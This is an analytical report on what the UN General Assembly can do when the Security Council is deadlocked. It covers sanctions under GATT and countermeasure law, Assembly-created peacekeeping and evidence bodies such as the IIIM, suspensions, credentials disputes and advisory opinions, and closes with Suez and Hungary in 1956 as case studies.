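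Some states argue that economic pressure can still amount to unlawful intervention. The Court did not accept this in the Nicaragua case, although the American measures included a trade embargo and an end to economic aid. It did find that the embargo undermined a treaty of friendship and commerce between the United States and Nicaragua, so the embargo was unlawful under that treaty though lawful under general international law.

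Many more states have made such treaty promises today than in 1951. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally forbids members to ban exports to one another. The GATT was not an obstacle to the embargo on mainland China because the government on Taiwan had withdrawn from it in 1950. All five permanent members of the Security Council now belong to the WTO, which the People's Republic joined in 2001. A WTO member that banned exports of machine tools to any of them would need a legal justification.

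### Two clauses that speak of obligations

An embargo ordered by the Security Council overrides a member's promise to trade. Article 25 of the Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other agreement. A General Assembly recommendation creates no obligation that could prevail over a trade agreement.

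GATT Article XXI(c) has the same limit. It allows a member to take action "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain peace and security. A government could argue that Article 2(5) of the Charter obliges members to give the UN every assistance in any action it takes. But that reading would turn almost any Assembly recommendation on sanctions into a duty, which the drafters plainly did not intend.

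Lawyers generally accept that Article 103 applies even when the Council only authorises states to do something and does not oblige them to do it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took this view in 2007 in a case about detention in Iraq. Ramsden explains that this wider reading rests on long practice and on the need to make the Council's Chapter VII powers workable. The Assembly has no comparable enforcement powers, so the same reasoning does not easily extend to it.

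### The national-security exception

A government that stopped the machine-tool exports would do better to rely on Article XXI(b), which does not mention the UN. It allows a member to take action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or other goods that supply a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Restrictions on AI chips would probably have to rest on the same clause.

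The United States has long held that each government alone decides whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on goods passing through Russia from Ukraine. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists, but that the government has wide discretion over what its security requires. The panel found that there was an emergency and ruled for Russia. Its evidence included the Assembly's recognition that the situation between the two countries involved armed conflict.

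The Assembly resolution helped to prove a fact on which the exception depended, but it did not authorise Russia's restrictions, and Russia had not acted at the Assembly's request. Similarly, an Assembly finding that a country's weapons programme threatened peace could help a government show that it faced an emergency when it stopped exporting machine tools. A panel would still have to consider the government's own reasons.

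The exception also covers only the agreement that contains it. A government with a separate investment or aviation treaty would need to check whether that treaty has a similar clause, since some do not.

### Countermeasures by states not directly injured

If no exception applies, a state may be able to justify its sanctions as countermeasures if the target broke the law first. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in response to another state's breach. It must be proportionate, aim to bring the other state back into compliance, and end when the breach does. It may not involve force or violate basic human rights.

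An injured state clearly has this right. If country A breaks a treaty with country B, B may suspend some of its own duties towards A. It is harder to say whether country C may do the same. Much of the debate concerns obligations that a state owes to all others, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. Every state may demand that a violator stop, but it is less clear that every state may break its own treaties to add pressure.

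In 2001 the International Law Commission found that practice was still limited and uncertain, so its articles neither allow nor forbid countermeasures by states that are not directly injured. Ramsden takes the more permissive view and thinks the Assembly could usefully coordinate them. A large majority could confirm that the target had broken the law and that the proposed response was proportionate, which would reduce the risk of powerful states abusing the right. Franchini, in *Extraterritorial Sanctions in Response to Global Security Challenges*, similarly argues that sanctions may be lawful if they track measures the Assembly has recommended.

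The opposite view also has strong support. *Third party countermeasures making custom out of ambiguous practice*, an article written after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, argues that the commission was right to leave such a rule out. Although states have imposed many more sanctions since then, the article finds little progress in establishing that they accept the rule as law. This is partly because governments seldom say which legal ground they rely on. A state that freezes another's assets may believe it is taking a countermeasure, using a treaty exception, or breaking no rule at all, and only the first belief would be evidence for the right. White, in *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, calls enforcement without armed force one of the least developed areas of international law.

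This problem may not arise for some treaties. Under the commission's articles, a state also counts as injured if the breach radically changes the position of every other state to which the obligation is owed. The commission gave disarmament treaties as an example, because each party limits itself only on condition that the others do too. If one party secretly rearmed, all the others could claim to be injured and take countermeasures without a recommendation from the Assembly. States outside the treaty could not rely on this rule.

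### The Assembly's own criticism of sanctions

A government that cites an Assembly resolution to defend its sanctions would face the objection that the Assembly condemns sanctions. Most years the Assembly adopts resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", meaning economic pressure by one state or group of states without a UN mandate. *An Exploration of the General Assembly's Troubled Relationship with Unilateral Sanctions* (Barber, 2021) examines how these resolutions fit with the Assembly's record of recommending sanctions. The Assembly sometimes rejected economic coercion and recommended sanctions within a short period. On 12 December 1974 it adopted a charter of states' economic rights that rejected economic coercion, and four days later it called for measures against South Africa.

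Barber argues that a careful reading removes much of the contradiction. Many of the resolutions condemn only measures that violate international law or the Charter. One series objects to measures "not authorized by relevant organs of the United Nations". This phrase could include the Assembly, though governments that oppose sanctions usually insist that only the Council can authorise them.

The condemnations also have limited legal weight. Alexandra Hofer concludes that they do not meet the tests for a new rule of customary law, although they show a divide between developed and developing countries. Some governments that vote for them also impose sanctions. Russia supported a condemnation in December 2012, the same month it adopted a law sanctioning foreigners it accused of violating Russians' rights.

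The criticism matters more politically, because many developing countries see sanctions as a tool that rich states use against poor ones, and their votes decide whether the Assembly can reach a two-thirds majority. They would find it much easier to support a draft resolution calling for limited measures in response to a clearly described breach than one calling for general economic isolation.

### Whether a recommendation can excuse a breach

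If all these grounds fail, a government might argue that the Assembly's recommendation is itself an excuse. The best evidence for this dates from the early 1950s. In 1951 the Collective Measures Committee said that states "should not be subjected to legal liabilities under treaties" for carrying out UN collective measures, expressly including those the UN had only recommended. The Assembly endorsed the committee's work in 1953. Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge on the International Court of Justice, later wrote that Assembly recommendations might "on proper occasions" legally authorise states to act.

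Ramsden also sets out a broader argument from Resolution 377. When the Council fails, the Assembly takes over part of the Council's task, so sanctions under a Uniting for Peace resolution could count as action by the UN itself. States carrying them out would be protected much as they are when they carry out a Council decision. It would also be unfair for the UN to ask its members for help and then leave them to pay damages for giving it.

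This evidence is weaker than it looks. The committee wrote that states "should" not face liability, which reads more like a proposal than a description of the law. Lauterpacht did not develop his remark, and the case before him concerned whether South Africa had to follow the Assembly's recommendations, not whether they could excuse breaches by other states. The International Law Commission's 2001 list of excuses does not include an Assembly vote. The Assembly also cannot remove a target's rights under a trade treaty, because the Charter gives it no power to change treaties. No court is known to have excused a breach only because the Assembly recommended it.

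A related argument uses the law of treaties, which lets a party withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a fundamental change of circumstances. The Netherlands relied on this in the 1980s to suspend a long-term aid treaty with Suriname, whose agents had killed 15 political opponents. Ramsden thinks an Assembly resolution could help prove such a change. But the conditions are strict, the state has to notify the other party, and if that party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. This procedure would be too slow for an urgent embargo.

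The narrower view, that a recommendation alone does not excuse a breach, therefore has better support. Ramsden, who is more sympathetic to the Assembly's powers than many lawyers, also concludes that its resolutions cannot automatically release a state from its obligations. They can provide strong evidence that another excuse applies. A government that wanted to follow the Assembly and break a trade agreement should plead the security exception first and countermeasures second, and use the resolution to prove the facts each defence depends on.

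## What the Assembly can set up or decide by itself

The Assembly can make decisions on matters inside the UN that take effect at once, unlike a recommended embargo, which has no effect unless governments carry it out. It can approve the organisation's budget, create its own bodies, decide who takes part in its work and ask the International Court of Justice for a legal opinion. None of this needs a vote in the Council, so no permanent member can veto it. In its 1962 opinion on UN expenses, quoted by Gaston, the Court said that some Assembly decisions have "dispositive force and effect", meaning that they settle a matter rather than just express a wish.

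### The budget

Under Article 17 of the Charter, the Assembly approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members, who must pay their shares. The Secretary-General proposes a budget each year, the Assembly's budget committee negotiates it, and the full Assembly adopts it, by a two-thirds majority if there is a vote. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, and largely follows a plan to cut almost 19 per cent of staff posts, according to the research institute IISD.

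Peacekeeping has separate budgets. In June 2025 the Assembly approved $5.38 billion for the following 12 months, as Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $5.4 billion UN peacekeeping budget for 2025-2026* (2025) reports. Only the budget for the UN force in Lebanon went to a vote, and it passed by 147 votes to 3, with 1 abstention. The United States, Argentina and Israel voted against it. The United States could have vetoed the force's mandate in the Council, but it could not veto the budget in the Assembly and still owed its share of the cost.

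The Assembly has difficulty making members pay. The Charter's only penalty for nonpayment, in Article 19, is that members lose their Assembly vote once their arrears reach two years' contributions. The Soviet Union passed that limit in 1964 by refusing to pay for the missions in Egypt and the Congo. The United States wanted to apply the penalty, and the Soviet Union threatened to leave the UN. To prevent a confrontation, the Assembly avoided formal votes for almost all of its 1964–65 session, and in August 1965 the United States stopped pressing for the penalty. Losing its Assembly vote would not have affected the Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council.

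Large contributors also have more influence over the budget than their single votes give them. The Assembly assesses the United States for 22 per cent of the regular budget and China for about 20 per cent, so the UN runs short of cash if either pays late. Since 1986 members have tried to agree on budgets by consensus, which gives the biggest contributors bargaining power. The Assembly can approve funding for a new body over a permanent member's objection, but it cannot be sure the money will arrive.

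### The force of 1956

Article 22 lets the Assembly create "such subsidiary organs as it deems necessary for the performance of its functions". These can be small committees or large military missions. Just Security points out that the Assembly decides to establish such a mission, or asks the Secretary-General to set it up, rather than "recommending" it.

The Assembly created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, the UN Emergency Force, during the Suez crisis. On 4 November 1956 it adopted a Canadian proposal asking Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld for a plan for the force within 48 hours. The vote was 57 to none, and 19 countries abstained, including Egypt, France, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. The next day the Assembly set up a command under a Canadian general, E. L. M. Burns, who was already leading UN truce observers in the region. The first soldiers reached Egypt on 15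 November. At its peak the force had about 6,000 troops from ten countries, none of them permanent members of the Council.

The force's task was to supervise the ceasefire and later the withdrawal of foreign troops. It had no authority to drive anyone out, and it needed Egypt's consent to enter. Egypt used this requirement to influence which troops were sent. It objected to the Queen's Own Rifles, a Canadian infantry regiment whose name and uniforms seemed too British, and Canada sent support units instead. Israel did not allow the force on its side of the border, so the troops patrolled only the Egyptian side.

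The force helped keep that border fairly quiet for ten years. In May 1967 Egypt told it to leave, and Secretary-General U Thant agreed. War broke out on 5 June, before the last troops had gone. Critics said Thant should have taken the request to the Assembly first. A debate might have gained some time, but it could not have given the force a right to stay. India and Yugoslavia, two of the main contributors, were also already prepared to withdraw their soldiers.

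### Later missions

United Nations University's *Peace Operations and Other Operational Bodies* (2024) lists more than a dozen missions and similar bodies that the Assembly created, extended or supported. In 1962 the Assembly authorised the first UN mission to govern a territory, in West New Guinea, now part of Indonesia. It later sent observers to Eritrea's independence referendum and a human rights mission to Haiti, which it ran jointly with the Organization of American States.

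The Assembly's mission in Guatemala shows why it can be useful to have a source of authority besides the Council. The Assembly set up the mission in 1994, at the request of both sides in the civil war, to monitor human rights while they were still negotiating. When they reached a final settlement, the Council considered adding military observers. China vetoed this in January 1997 because Guatemala had ties with Taiwan, but relented ten days later. The civilian mission could continue whatever the Council decided, because its mandate came from the Assembly.

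The Assembly has not created a new peacekeeping or political mission since 2000. United Nations University attributes this to changing political preferences, not to any legal limit. Its paper *Could the General Assembly authorize peacekeepers to address ongoing crises?* adds that the Assembly usually defers to the Council unless the Council is divided or the parties ask the Assembly to act. The Council was often divided in 2025 and 2026, so deference alone does not explain why the Assembly has done so little. A new mission also needs money, troops and a willing host country.

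### Options for Western Sahara

Gaston wants the Assembly to preserve functions of the closed Western Sahara mission, including monitoring the ceasefire line between Morocco and the Polisario Front, keeping the two sides in contact and helping to calm tensions. This work remained important after the ceasefire broke down in 2020. Her earlier studies of Assembly practice describe three kinds of precedent that could apply.

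The Assembly could create a new mission, as it did for Egypt. The mission would need Morocco's cooperation, because Morocco controls most of Western Sahara, even though the UN does not recognise its sovereignty there. In 2016 Morocco used this control to expel dozens of civilian staff from the existing UN mission after Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon described Morocco's presence as an occupation. Morocco would have little reason to accept a new mission that was still preparing for a referendum on independence.

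The Assembly could also keep an existing Council mission going or change its tasks. In 1958 it asked the Secretary-General to help arrange the withdrawal of foreign troops from Lebanon and Jordan, which in effect gave the Council's observers in Lebanon a new task. In 1960 it strengthened the mandate of the Council's force in the Congo, and later extended that operation by continuing to fund it. In both cases the Council returned to the matter and tacitly accepted the changes, according to United Nations University. Both missions were still running when the Assembly acted, whereas the mandate in Western Sahara had already expired, so the Assembly would have had to revive a mission that was closing.

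On a smaller scale, the Assembly can set up a stopgap office. When the Council's mission in Afghanistan and Pakistan lapsed in 1990, a UN office with an Assembly mandate took over some of its tasks. The office had military advisers but no armed peacekeepers. United Nations University's *United Nations Special Mission to Afghanistan* (2024) describes the Assembly mission that followed, which supported political dialogue through much of the 1990s.

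The stopgap is the most realistic of these options for Western Sahara because it costs the least and requires the least from Morocco. A small office could keep the parties in contact and collect reports of incidents. But without permission to enter the territory, it could not watch the ceasefire line, the part of the mission's work that was hardest to do from elsewhere.

### Evidence bodies and where they can go

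The Assembly can also create bodies to establish facts or collect evidence, or encourage other institutions to do so.

| Body | How it began | Assembly vote (for, against, abstaining) | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special Committee on the Problem of Hungary | Assembly, 1957 | 59–8–10 | Report on the Soviet intervention |
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | Assembly request, 1987 | No vote | Investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons |
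| Register of damage from the wall | Assembly, 2006 | 162–7–7 | Record Palestinian losses |
| Investigation mechanism for Syria | Assembly, 2016 | 105–15–52 | Prepare evidence for criminal trials |
| Institution on missing persons in Syria | Assembly, 2023 | 83–11–62 | Find out what happened to the missing |
| Register of damage for Ukraine | Assembly recommendation, 2022; Council of Europe, 2023 | 94–14–73 | Record losses from Russia's war |

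No state has to let these bodies in. In 1957 Hungary refused entry to the Assembly's five-state special committee. The committee instead interviewed 111 witnesses, mostly refugees, in New York and several European cities, and also used documents and radio broadcasts. It concluded that the Hungarian uprising had been spontaneous and that Soviet forces had crushed it. Its report made the official Soviet account harder to believe abroad, but Soviet troops stayed in Hungary.

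### The investigation mechanism for Syria

In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court. Only the Council can make such a referral for a country that has not accepted that court's authority. But the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) points out that the Assembly can authorise investigations that preserve evidence for national or international courts. The Assembly did this in December 2016 by creating the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM).

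The IIIM collects and analyses evidence of serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011 and prepares files for prosecutors. It cannot charge or arrest anyone and has no court of its own. Its main users are national prosecutors, especially in Europe, where some states can try certain crimes committed abroad under the principle of universal jurisdiction.

Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad did not cooperate with the IIIM, so for its first eight years the mechanism relied on witnesses abroad, material from Syrian civil society groups, open sources such as online videos, and information from states and other UN bodies. By 31 January 2026 it had received 544 requests for help from 17 jurisdictions, according to IIIM's *General Assembly Briefing on Syria* (2026). The continued requests suggest that prosecutors found its material useful, although the total does not measure convictions.

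After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let the IIIM carry out investigative work inside Syria for the first time, including at a detention facility. But under its terms of reference, the IIIM shares evidence only for proceedings that respect fair-trial standards and exclude the death penalty, which Syrian law still allows. IIIM (2026) told the Assembly that its regular budget had not grown since 2020 despite the larger workload, and that voluntary contributions did not cover the shortfall.

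Russia has challenged the mechanism's legality from the start. In 2017 it argued that preparing criminal files was a job for prosecutors, and that the Assembly could not give a subsidiary body powers it did not have itself. In the Assembly's 2025–26 session, a Russian delegate told the budget committee that creating the mechanism and including it in the UN budget had involved grave violations, according to an automatic UN transcript.

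The argument that the Assembly lacked the power to create the IIIM is weak. In 1954 the International Court of Justice held that the Assembly could create a tribunal to decide staff disputes, and that the tribunal's judgments would bind the Assembly, even though the Assembly is not a court. That case concerned the UN's own employees, so it does not show that the Assembly could set up a criminal court for Syrians. But the IIIM collects and analyses information for states that ask for it and does not judge anyone, so its work is much closer to the fact-finding that the Assembly has done since the 1940s.

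### Syria's missing people

In June 2023 the Assembly created the Independent Institution on Missing Persons to find out what happened to everyone missing in Syria and to support their families. Syrian families and civil society groups had campaigned for it, as IIIM noted when it welcomed the decision. United Nations' *Fifth Committee Examines $3 Million Financing of New Mission on Missing Persons* shows that several delegations objected to both the institution and its start-up budget.

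The institution's head, Karla Quintana, told the Assembly in July 2026 that it had processed more than 75,000 documents over the previous year, over nine times as many as in the period before. It had also begun to give some families information about their relatives, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*. These results are early, and hundreds of thousands of families in the country are waiting for answers.

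In May 2025, the institution asked for permission to open an office in Damascus. More than a year later, it had received no answer and still had no office in Syria. Its staff could visit the country but had not been able to meet families outside the capital. Syria's new government says it supports the institution's work, but insists on Syrian sovereignty and on the leading role of its own commission. Investigators therefore still need consent after a hostile government falls, and a friendlier government can limit an investigation by not replying to requests.

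### Alleged chemical and biological attacks

Iraq used chemical weapons during the Iran–Iraq war, and UN teams investigated reports of attacks, but they had no permanent procedure for doing so. In 1987 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate whenever a member state reported a possible use of chemical or biological weapons, and the Council endorsed the arrangement the following year. The arrangement, usually called the Secretary-General's Mechanism, has no standing team of inspectors. Governments nominate experts and laboratories for a roster, and the Secretary-General chooses from it for each investigation.

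The Secretary-General can begin an investigation without a vote in the General Assembly or the Security Council. In March 2013 Syria asked for one, accusing rebels of a chemical attack near Aleppo, and France and the United Kingdom asked for an investigation of other incidents too. Ban Ki-moon appointed a team within days, but Syria and the UN then argued for months over where it could go. The inspectors did not arrive in Damascus until 18 August.

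Three days later a much larger attack struck Ghouta, on the edge of the capital. The team, already nearby, reached the area within a week under a temporary ceasefire. It took blood, soil and rocket samples and interviewed survivors. In September it reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had hit the area.

The report did not name the attacker, because the team's mandate was only to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons. But its findings made it very hard to deny that an attack had happened, and its details about the rockets helped others work out who was responsible. The months of delay would have mattered much more if the team had been examining only the attack near Aleppo, where traces had time to fade and witnesses had time to leave.

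### Registers of damage

In November 2022 the Assembly found that Russia should be held responsible for its violations of international law in Ukraine, including by paying reparations. It recommended that states work with Ukraine to create an international register of damage. The Council of Europe, not the Assembly, created the register in May 2023. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, and it had expelled Russia in March 2022. The register is based in The Hague, and the participating states and the European Union fund it with their own contributions, not through the UN budget.

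The register began accepting claims in April 2024 and has since received tens of thousands. It records claims and evidence but does not decide how much anyone should receive. In December 2025 more than 30 states signed a convention to create a commission that would decide the amounts. Russia has refused to take part, and an award by the commission would not by itself make Russia pay.

This arrangement had advantages over a new UN body. The states that wanted a register could design and fund it without asking the rest of the Assembly to pay, and Ukraine's consent gave them access to much of the damage. The Assembly's recommendation showed wider support, though 87 states voted against it or abstained.

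The Assembly's own experience suggests that claimants may wait a long time for compensation. In 2006 it set up a register of damage caused by Israel's wall in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, after the Court found in 2004 that Israel owed reparations. Palestinians have submitted tens of thousands of claims, but there is still no scheme to compensate them.

### Removing a state from a UN body

The Assembly elects the 47 members of the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body. The 2006 resolution that created the Council lets the Assembly suspend a member that commits gross and systematic human rights violations. Suspension requires a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. The Assembly first suspended a member, Libya, in 2011.

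On 7 April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. China voted against the suspension. Russia then announced that it was giving up its membership, so it could still attend Council meetings as an observer but could no longer vote. Russia ran for a seat again in October 2023 but received 83 votes and lost to Albania and Bulgaria, which took the two available seats.

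Suspension from the Human Rights Council is one of the few penalties the Assembly can impose directly on a permanent member. The Assembly could suspend Russia because it had created the Human Rights Council and kept the power to suspend its members. The suspension did not affect Russia's UN membership or its Security Council seat, and it did not stop the war.

### South Africa's credentials

Every delegation to the Assembly presents credentials, which show that its government has authorised it to speak. A nine-member committee examines them, and the Assembly makes the final decision. The process is normally routine, but opponents of apartheid used it to exclude South Africa.

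The Assembly had already refused South Africa's credentials for several years, but successive Assembly presidents treated this as a protest and let the delegates stay. On 30 September 1974 the Assembly refused the credentials again and asked the Security Council to review South Africa's relationship with the UN. A month later France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed a draft resolution to expel South Africa from the UN. On 12 November the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that the delegation could no longer take part in the session. The Assembly upheld his ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions, and South Africa did not return to the Assembly until 1994.

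The legal basis for this was doubtful. In 1970 the UN's Legal Counsel had advised that credentials were about whether the right authorities had appointed the delegates, and that refusing them for other reasons would in effect suspend a member without following Article 5 of the Charter. Supporters replied that a government chosen by a small white minority could not represent South Africa. That is a serious moral argument, but the Assembly did not apply the same test to the many other member governments that had never won a free election.

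The sanction was also limited. South Africa remained a UN member and could still address the Security Council, which examines its own delegates' credentials. A permanent member in the same position could therefore lose its place in the Assembly but keep its veto.

The Assembly changed who held a permanent seat once, in 1971, when it recognised the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative and the Council accepted the change. But the Assembly was choosing between two governments that both claimed the seat. It could not use that method against a government with no rival claimant.

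Political retaliation is another obstacle. In 1982, when some states wanted to reject Israel's credentials, the United States said it would leave the Assembly and withhold its payments if they succeeded. When Iran formally proposed the rejection that October, the Assembly voted 74 to 9, with 32 abstentions, to take no action.

### Why suspension and expulsion need the Council

The Assembly cannot suspend or expel a member unless the Council recommends it. Under Article 5, it may suspend a member's rights only if the Council has also already taken preventive or enforcement action against that member. Under Article 6, it may expel a member that has persistently violated the Charter's principles. A permanent member can block its own suspension or expulsion by vetoing the recommendation, and it can also block suspension by vetoing the earlier action that Article 5 requires.

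The Assembly cannot treat a blocked recommendation as if the Council had made it. In 1949 it asked the Court whether it could admit a new member when a veto had blocked the Council's recommendation. The Court said no the following year, because the Charter requires both a recommendation from the Council and a decision by the Assembly. Articles 5 and 6, on suspension and expulsion, also require both, so the answer would almost certainly be the same. The UN has never suspended or expelled a member under either article.

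### Asking the Court

Article 96 allows the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on "any legal question". States draft the question, and the Assembly votes on it. In 1994 it requested an opinion on nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The request passed with just under two-thirds of those voting, so a simple majority was enough. The Court then collects written statements, usually holds hearings, and publishes its answer. The process took seven months for the opinion on Israel's wall and more than two years for the opinion on climate change, which the Court gave in July 2025.

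The state under criticism cannot stop an advisory opinion by refusing to take part. In 1975 Spain objected to a request about Western Sahara, then its colony. The Court went ahead, reasoning that it was advising the Assembly, not judging Spain. It found that Morocco had no historical ties to the territory strong enough to override the inhabitants' right to self-determination. On the day the Court published its opinion, King Hassan II announced a mass march of Moroccan civilians into the territory, which took place three weeks later. The opinion is still central to Polisario's legal case, but Morocco holds most of the territory.

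An advisory opinion gives the Court's view of the obligations states already have and does not create new ones. It carries more weight than the Assembly's own view because the judges have to give legal reasons. A government considering countermeasures, for example, could use an opinion to show that the target had broken the law. Courts and legislators can also rely on it after the politics have changed.

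The Court's answer may be less useful than the Assembly hoped. In 1996 the Court said that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether this applied in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president cast the deciding vote. Nuclear-armed states could accept that answer, since their governments describe deterrence in similar terms. The Court also has no investigators of its own, so it has more difficulty with questions that depend on secret or disputed facts.

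### A recent request about aid to Palestinians

In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, which the Assembly had created in 1949. The laws barred the agency's operations and banned Israeli officials from contact with it. In December the Assembly asked the Court what obligations Israel had to the UN and other organisations working in the Occupied Palestinian Territory.

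The Court replied ten months later. As Gaston summarises the opinion, Israel had to allow and facilitate relief supplies, including those from UNRWA, cooperate with the UN in good faith, and respect the legal immunities of its agencies. In December 2025 the Assembly endorsed these findings and urged states to help carry them out. In June 2026 the Assembly's president chaired a conference to raise money and political support for UNRWA.

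Israel rejected the opinion. In January 2026 Israeli crews began demolishing buildings at UNRWA's headquarters in East Jerusalem, although the Court had said Israel must respect the immunity of UN property. The opinion did not protect the agency in practice, but it gave donors and UN lawyers a firmer legal position and may matter in later claims for compensation.

States can agree in advance to give an advisory opinion more force. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, if the UN and a member state disagree about the convention, the UN can ask the Court for an opinion that both must accept as decisive. In 1999 the Court found under this procedure that Malaysia had to respect the immunity of a UN human rights expert who was being sued for defamation in Malaysian courts. Malaysia had to accept the opinion as decisive because it had joined the convention, since a UN body's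 request alone does not give an opinion that force.

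## What happened when the Assembly acted against permanent members

Britain and France invaded Egypt in November 1956 and had left by Christmas, after the Assembly called on them to withdraw. The Assembly has made similar demands of the Soviet Union over Hungary and Afghanistan, the United States over Grenada, and Russia over Ukraine. None of these three states is known to have given up a military operation because of an Assembly vote.

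In all five cases, a permanent member had vetoed a draft resolution in the Council. The Council then referred four of the cases to the Assembly under Uniting for Peace. The Assembly took up Grenada on its own, in its regular session. The last column of the table gives the yes votes as a share of all UN members, because membership has grown from 76 at the time of the Suez crisis to 193 now.

| Date | Case | What the Assembly asked for | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Members voting yes |
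| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 Nov 1956 | Suez | Ceasefire, no further troop movements | 64–5–6 | 84% |
| 7 Nov 1956 | Suez | British, French and Israeli withdrawal | 65–1–10 | 86% |
| 4 Nov 1956 | Hungary | End of the Soviet attack, withdrawal | 50–8–15 | 66% |
| 14 Jan 1980 | Afghanistan | Withdrawal of foreign troops | 104–18–18 | 68% |
| 10 Nov 1987 | Afghanistan | Withdrawal of foreign troops | 123–19–11 | 77% |
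| 2 Nov 1983 | Grenada | Withdrawal of foreign troops | 108–9–27 | 68% |
| 2 Mar 2022 | Ukraine | Russian withdrawal | 141–5–35 | 73% |
| 12 Oct 2022 | Ukraine | No recognition of annexations, withdrawal | 143–5–35 | 74% |
| 23 Feb 2023 | Ukraine | Just peace, withdrawal | 141–7–32 | 73% |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Ukraine | Just peace, withdrawal | 93–18–65 | 48% |
| 3 Dec 2025 | Ukraine | Return of deported children | 91–12–57 | 47% |
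| 24 Feb 2026 | Ukraine | Ceasefire, return of detainees and deported civilians | 107–12–51 | 55% |

Suez drew the highest share of votes in favour, but the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the invasion. Their opposition helped to produce the large majority and also left Britain and France without a powerful protector, so the case does not show that a large majority makes a state comply.

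### Why Britain and France left Egypt

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which the British government and French investors largely owned. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France. Britain and France then demanded that Egypt and Israel pull their forces back from the canal, and began bombing Egypt when it refused. After Britain and France vetoed two draft resolutions in the Council, the United States took its call for a ceasefire to the Assembly. Only Australia and New Zealand joined Britain, France and Israel in voting against it.

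The vote did not stop the operation. British and French paratroopers landed three days later, on 5 November, and more troops came ashore the next day. That evening Britain ordered a ceasefire and France went along with it, although their forces held only the northern end of the canal.

The Soviet prime minister had hinted at rocket attacks, the Labour opposition was campaigning against the war, and Canada and India were unhappy with it. The most urgent pressure on Britain was probably financial.

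Britain was committed to keeping the pound close to $2.80. When investors sold pounds, the Bank of England had to buy them with its gold and dollars. Its reserves fell by about $279 million in November, to just under the $2 billion that the Treasury regarded as the safe minimum. Egypt had blocked the canal with sunken ships and Syrians had cut an oil pipeline, so Britain also needed dollars to buy oil from the Americas.

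Britain hoped to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The United States, the fund's largest shareholder, would not support a loan until Britain agreed to leave Egypt, and it also held back emergency oil supplies. On 3 December Britain announced that it would withdraw its troops. A week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion, part as an immediate loan and part as credit to draw on later. The last British and French troops left on 22 December.

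Fear of a currency crisis seems to have had an effect well before the money ran out. Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, reportedly told colleagues on 6 November that Britain had lost £100 million in a week, about three times the true figure. France was less vulnerable because it had arranged its own IMF credit before the invasion, and its leaders were keener to continue. But French forces were under British command and could not easily have carried on alone.

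### How much the Assembly contributed

The Assembly's most useful contribution was creating a peacekeeping force that let the British government present its retreat as a handover. On 3 November Britain and France had said they would stop fighting if a UN force took over, subject to several conditions, and the Assembly created the force over the following days. Without it, Britain might have taken longer to leave, or Egyptian and Israeli troops might have resumed fighting once it left.

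The Assembly also made it easier for the United States to put pressure on its allies. Washington could say it was defending a position shared by more than 60 governments, and did not have to act through the Council alongside the Soviet Union. This probably mattered less than the peacekeeping force, because President Eisenhower was already angry about the invasion and had his own reasons to oppose it.

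American financial pressure was the main cause of the withdrawal. The Assembly demanded withdrawal on 7 November and again on 24 November, noting with regret that all the British forces and two-thirds of the French were still in Egypt. Britain firmly committed to leave only when it could no longer defend the pound without American help. It would probably still have had to leave if the United States had applied the same pressure without an Assembly vote. A withdrawal by Christmas is hard to imagine if the United States had instead lent Britain the money it needed, even with the same Assembly resolutions.

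Israel's behaviour supports this view. It ignored Assembly demands for months, including two that passed by 74 votes to 2 in January and February 1957. It completed its withdrawal in March, after Eisenhower had publicly raised the possibility of UN pressure and the United States had given assurances about Israeli shipping. The UN force helped here too, by taking over the positions Israel left.

### Hungary in the same week

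Soviet troops attacked Budapest on 4 November 1956 to remove the government of Imre Nagy, who had announced that Hungary would leave the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Soviet Union vetoed an American draft resolution in the Council that day. The Council then referred the case to the Assembly, which voted a few hours later to call on the Soviet Union to stop its attack and withdraw, and to ask the Secretary-General to send observers.

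Hungary's new Soviet-installed government did not let the observers in. In December the Assembly condemned the Soviet Union by 55 votes to 8, with 13 abstentions. By then Soviet forces had crushed the uprising. About 2,500 Hungarians had died, and some 200,000 fled the country. The government executed Nagy in 1958, and the last Soviet troops left in 1991.

Suez and Hungary are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the Assembly's history. In both cases, the same governments, meeting in the same week, told permanent members to end an invasion but did not recommend economic sanctions. But the Soviet Union did not depend on American loans or oil, and the United States ruled out using force in Hungary because it could have led to nuclear war. No other state could put enough pressure on the Soviet Union to end the occupation.

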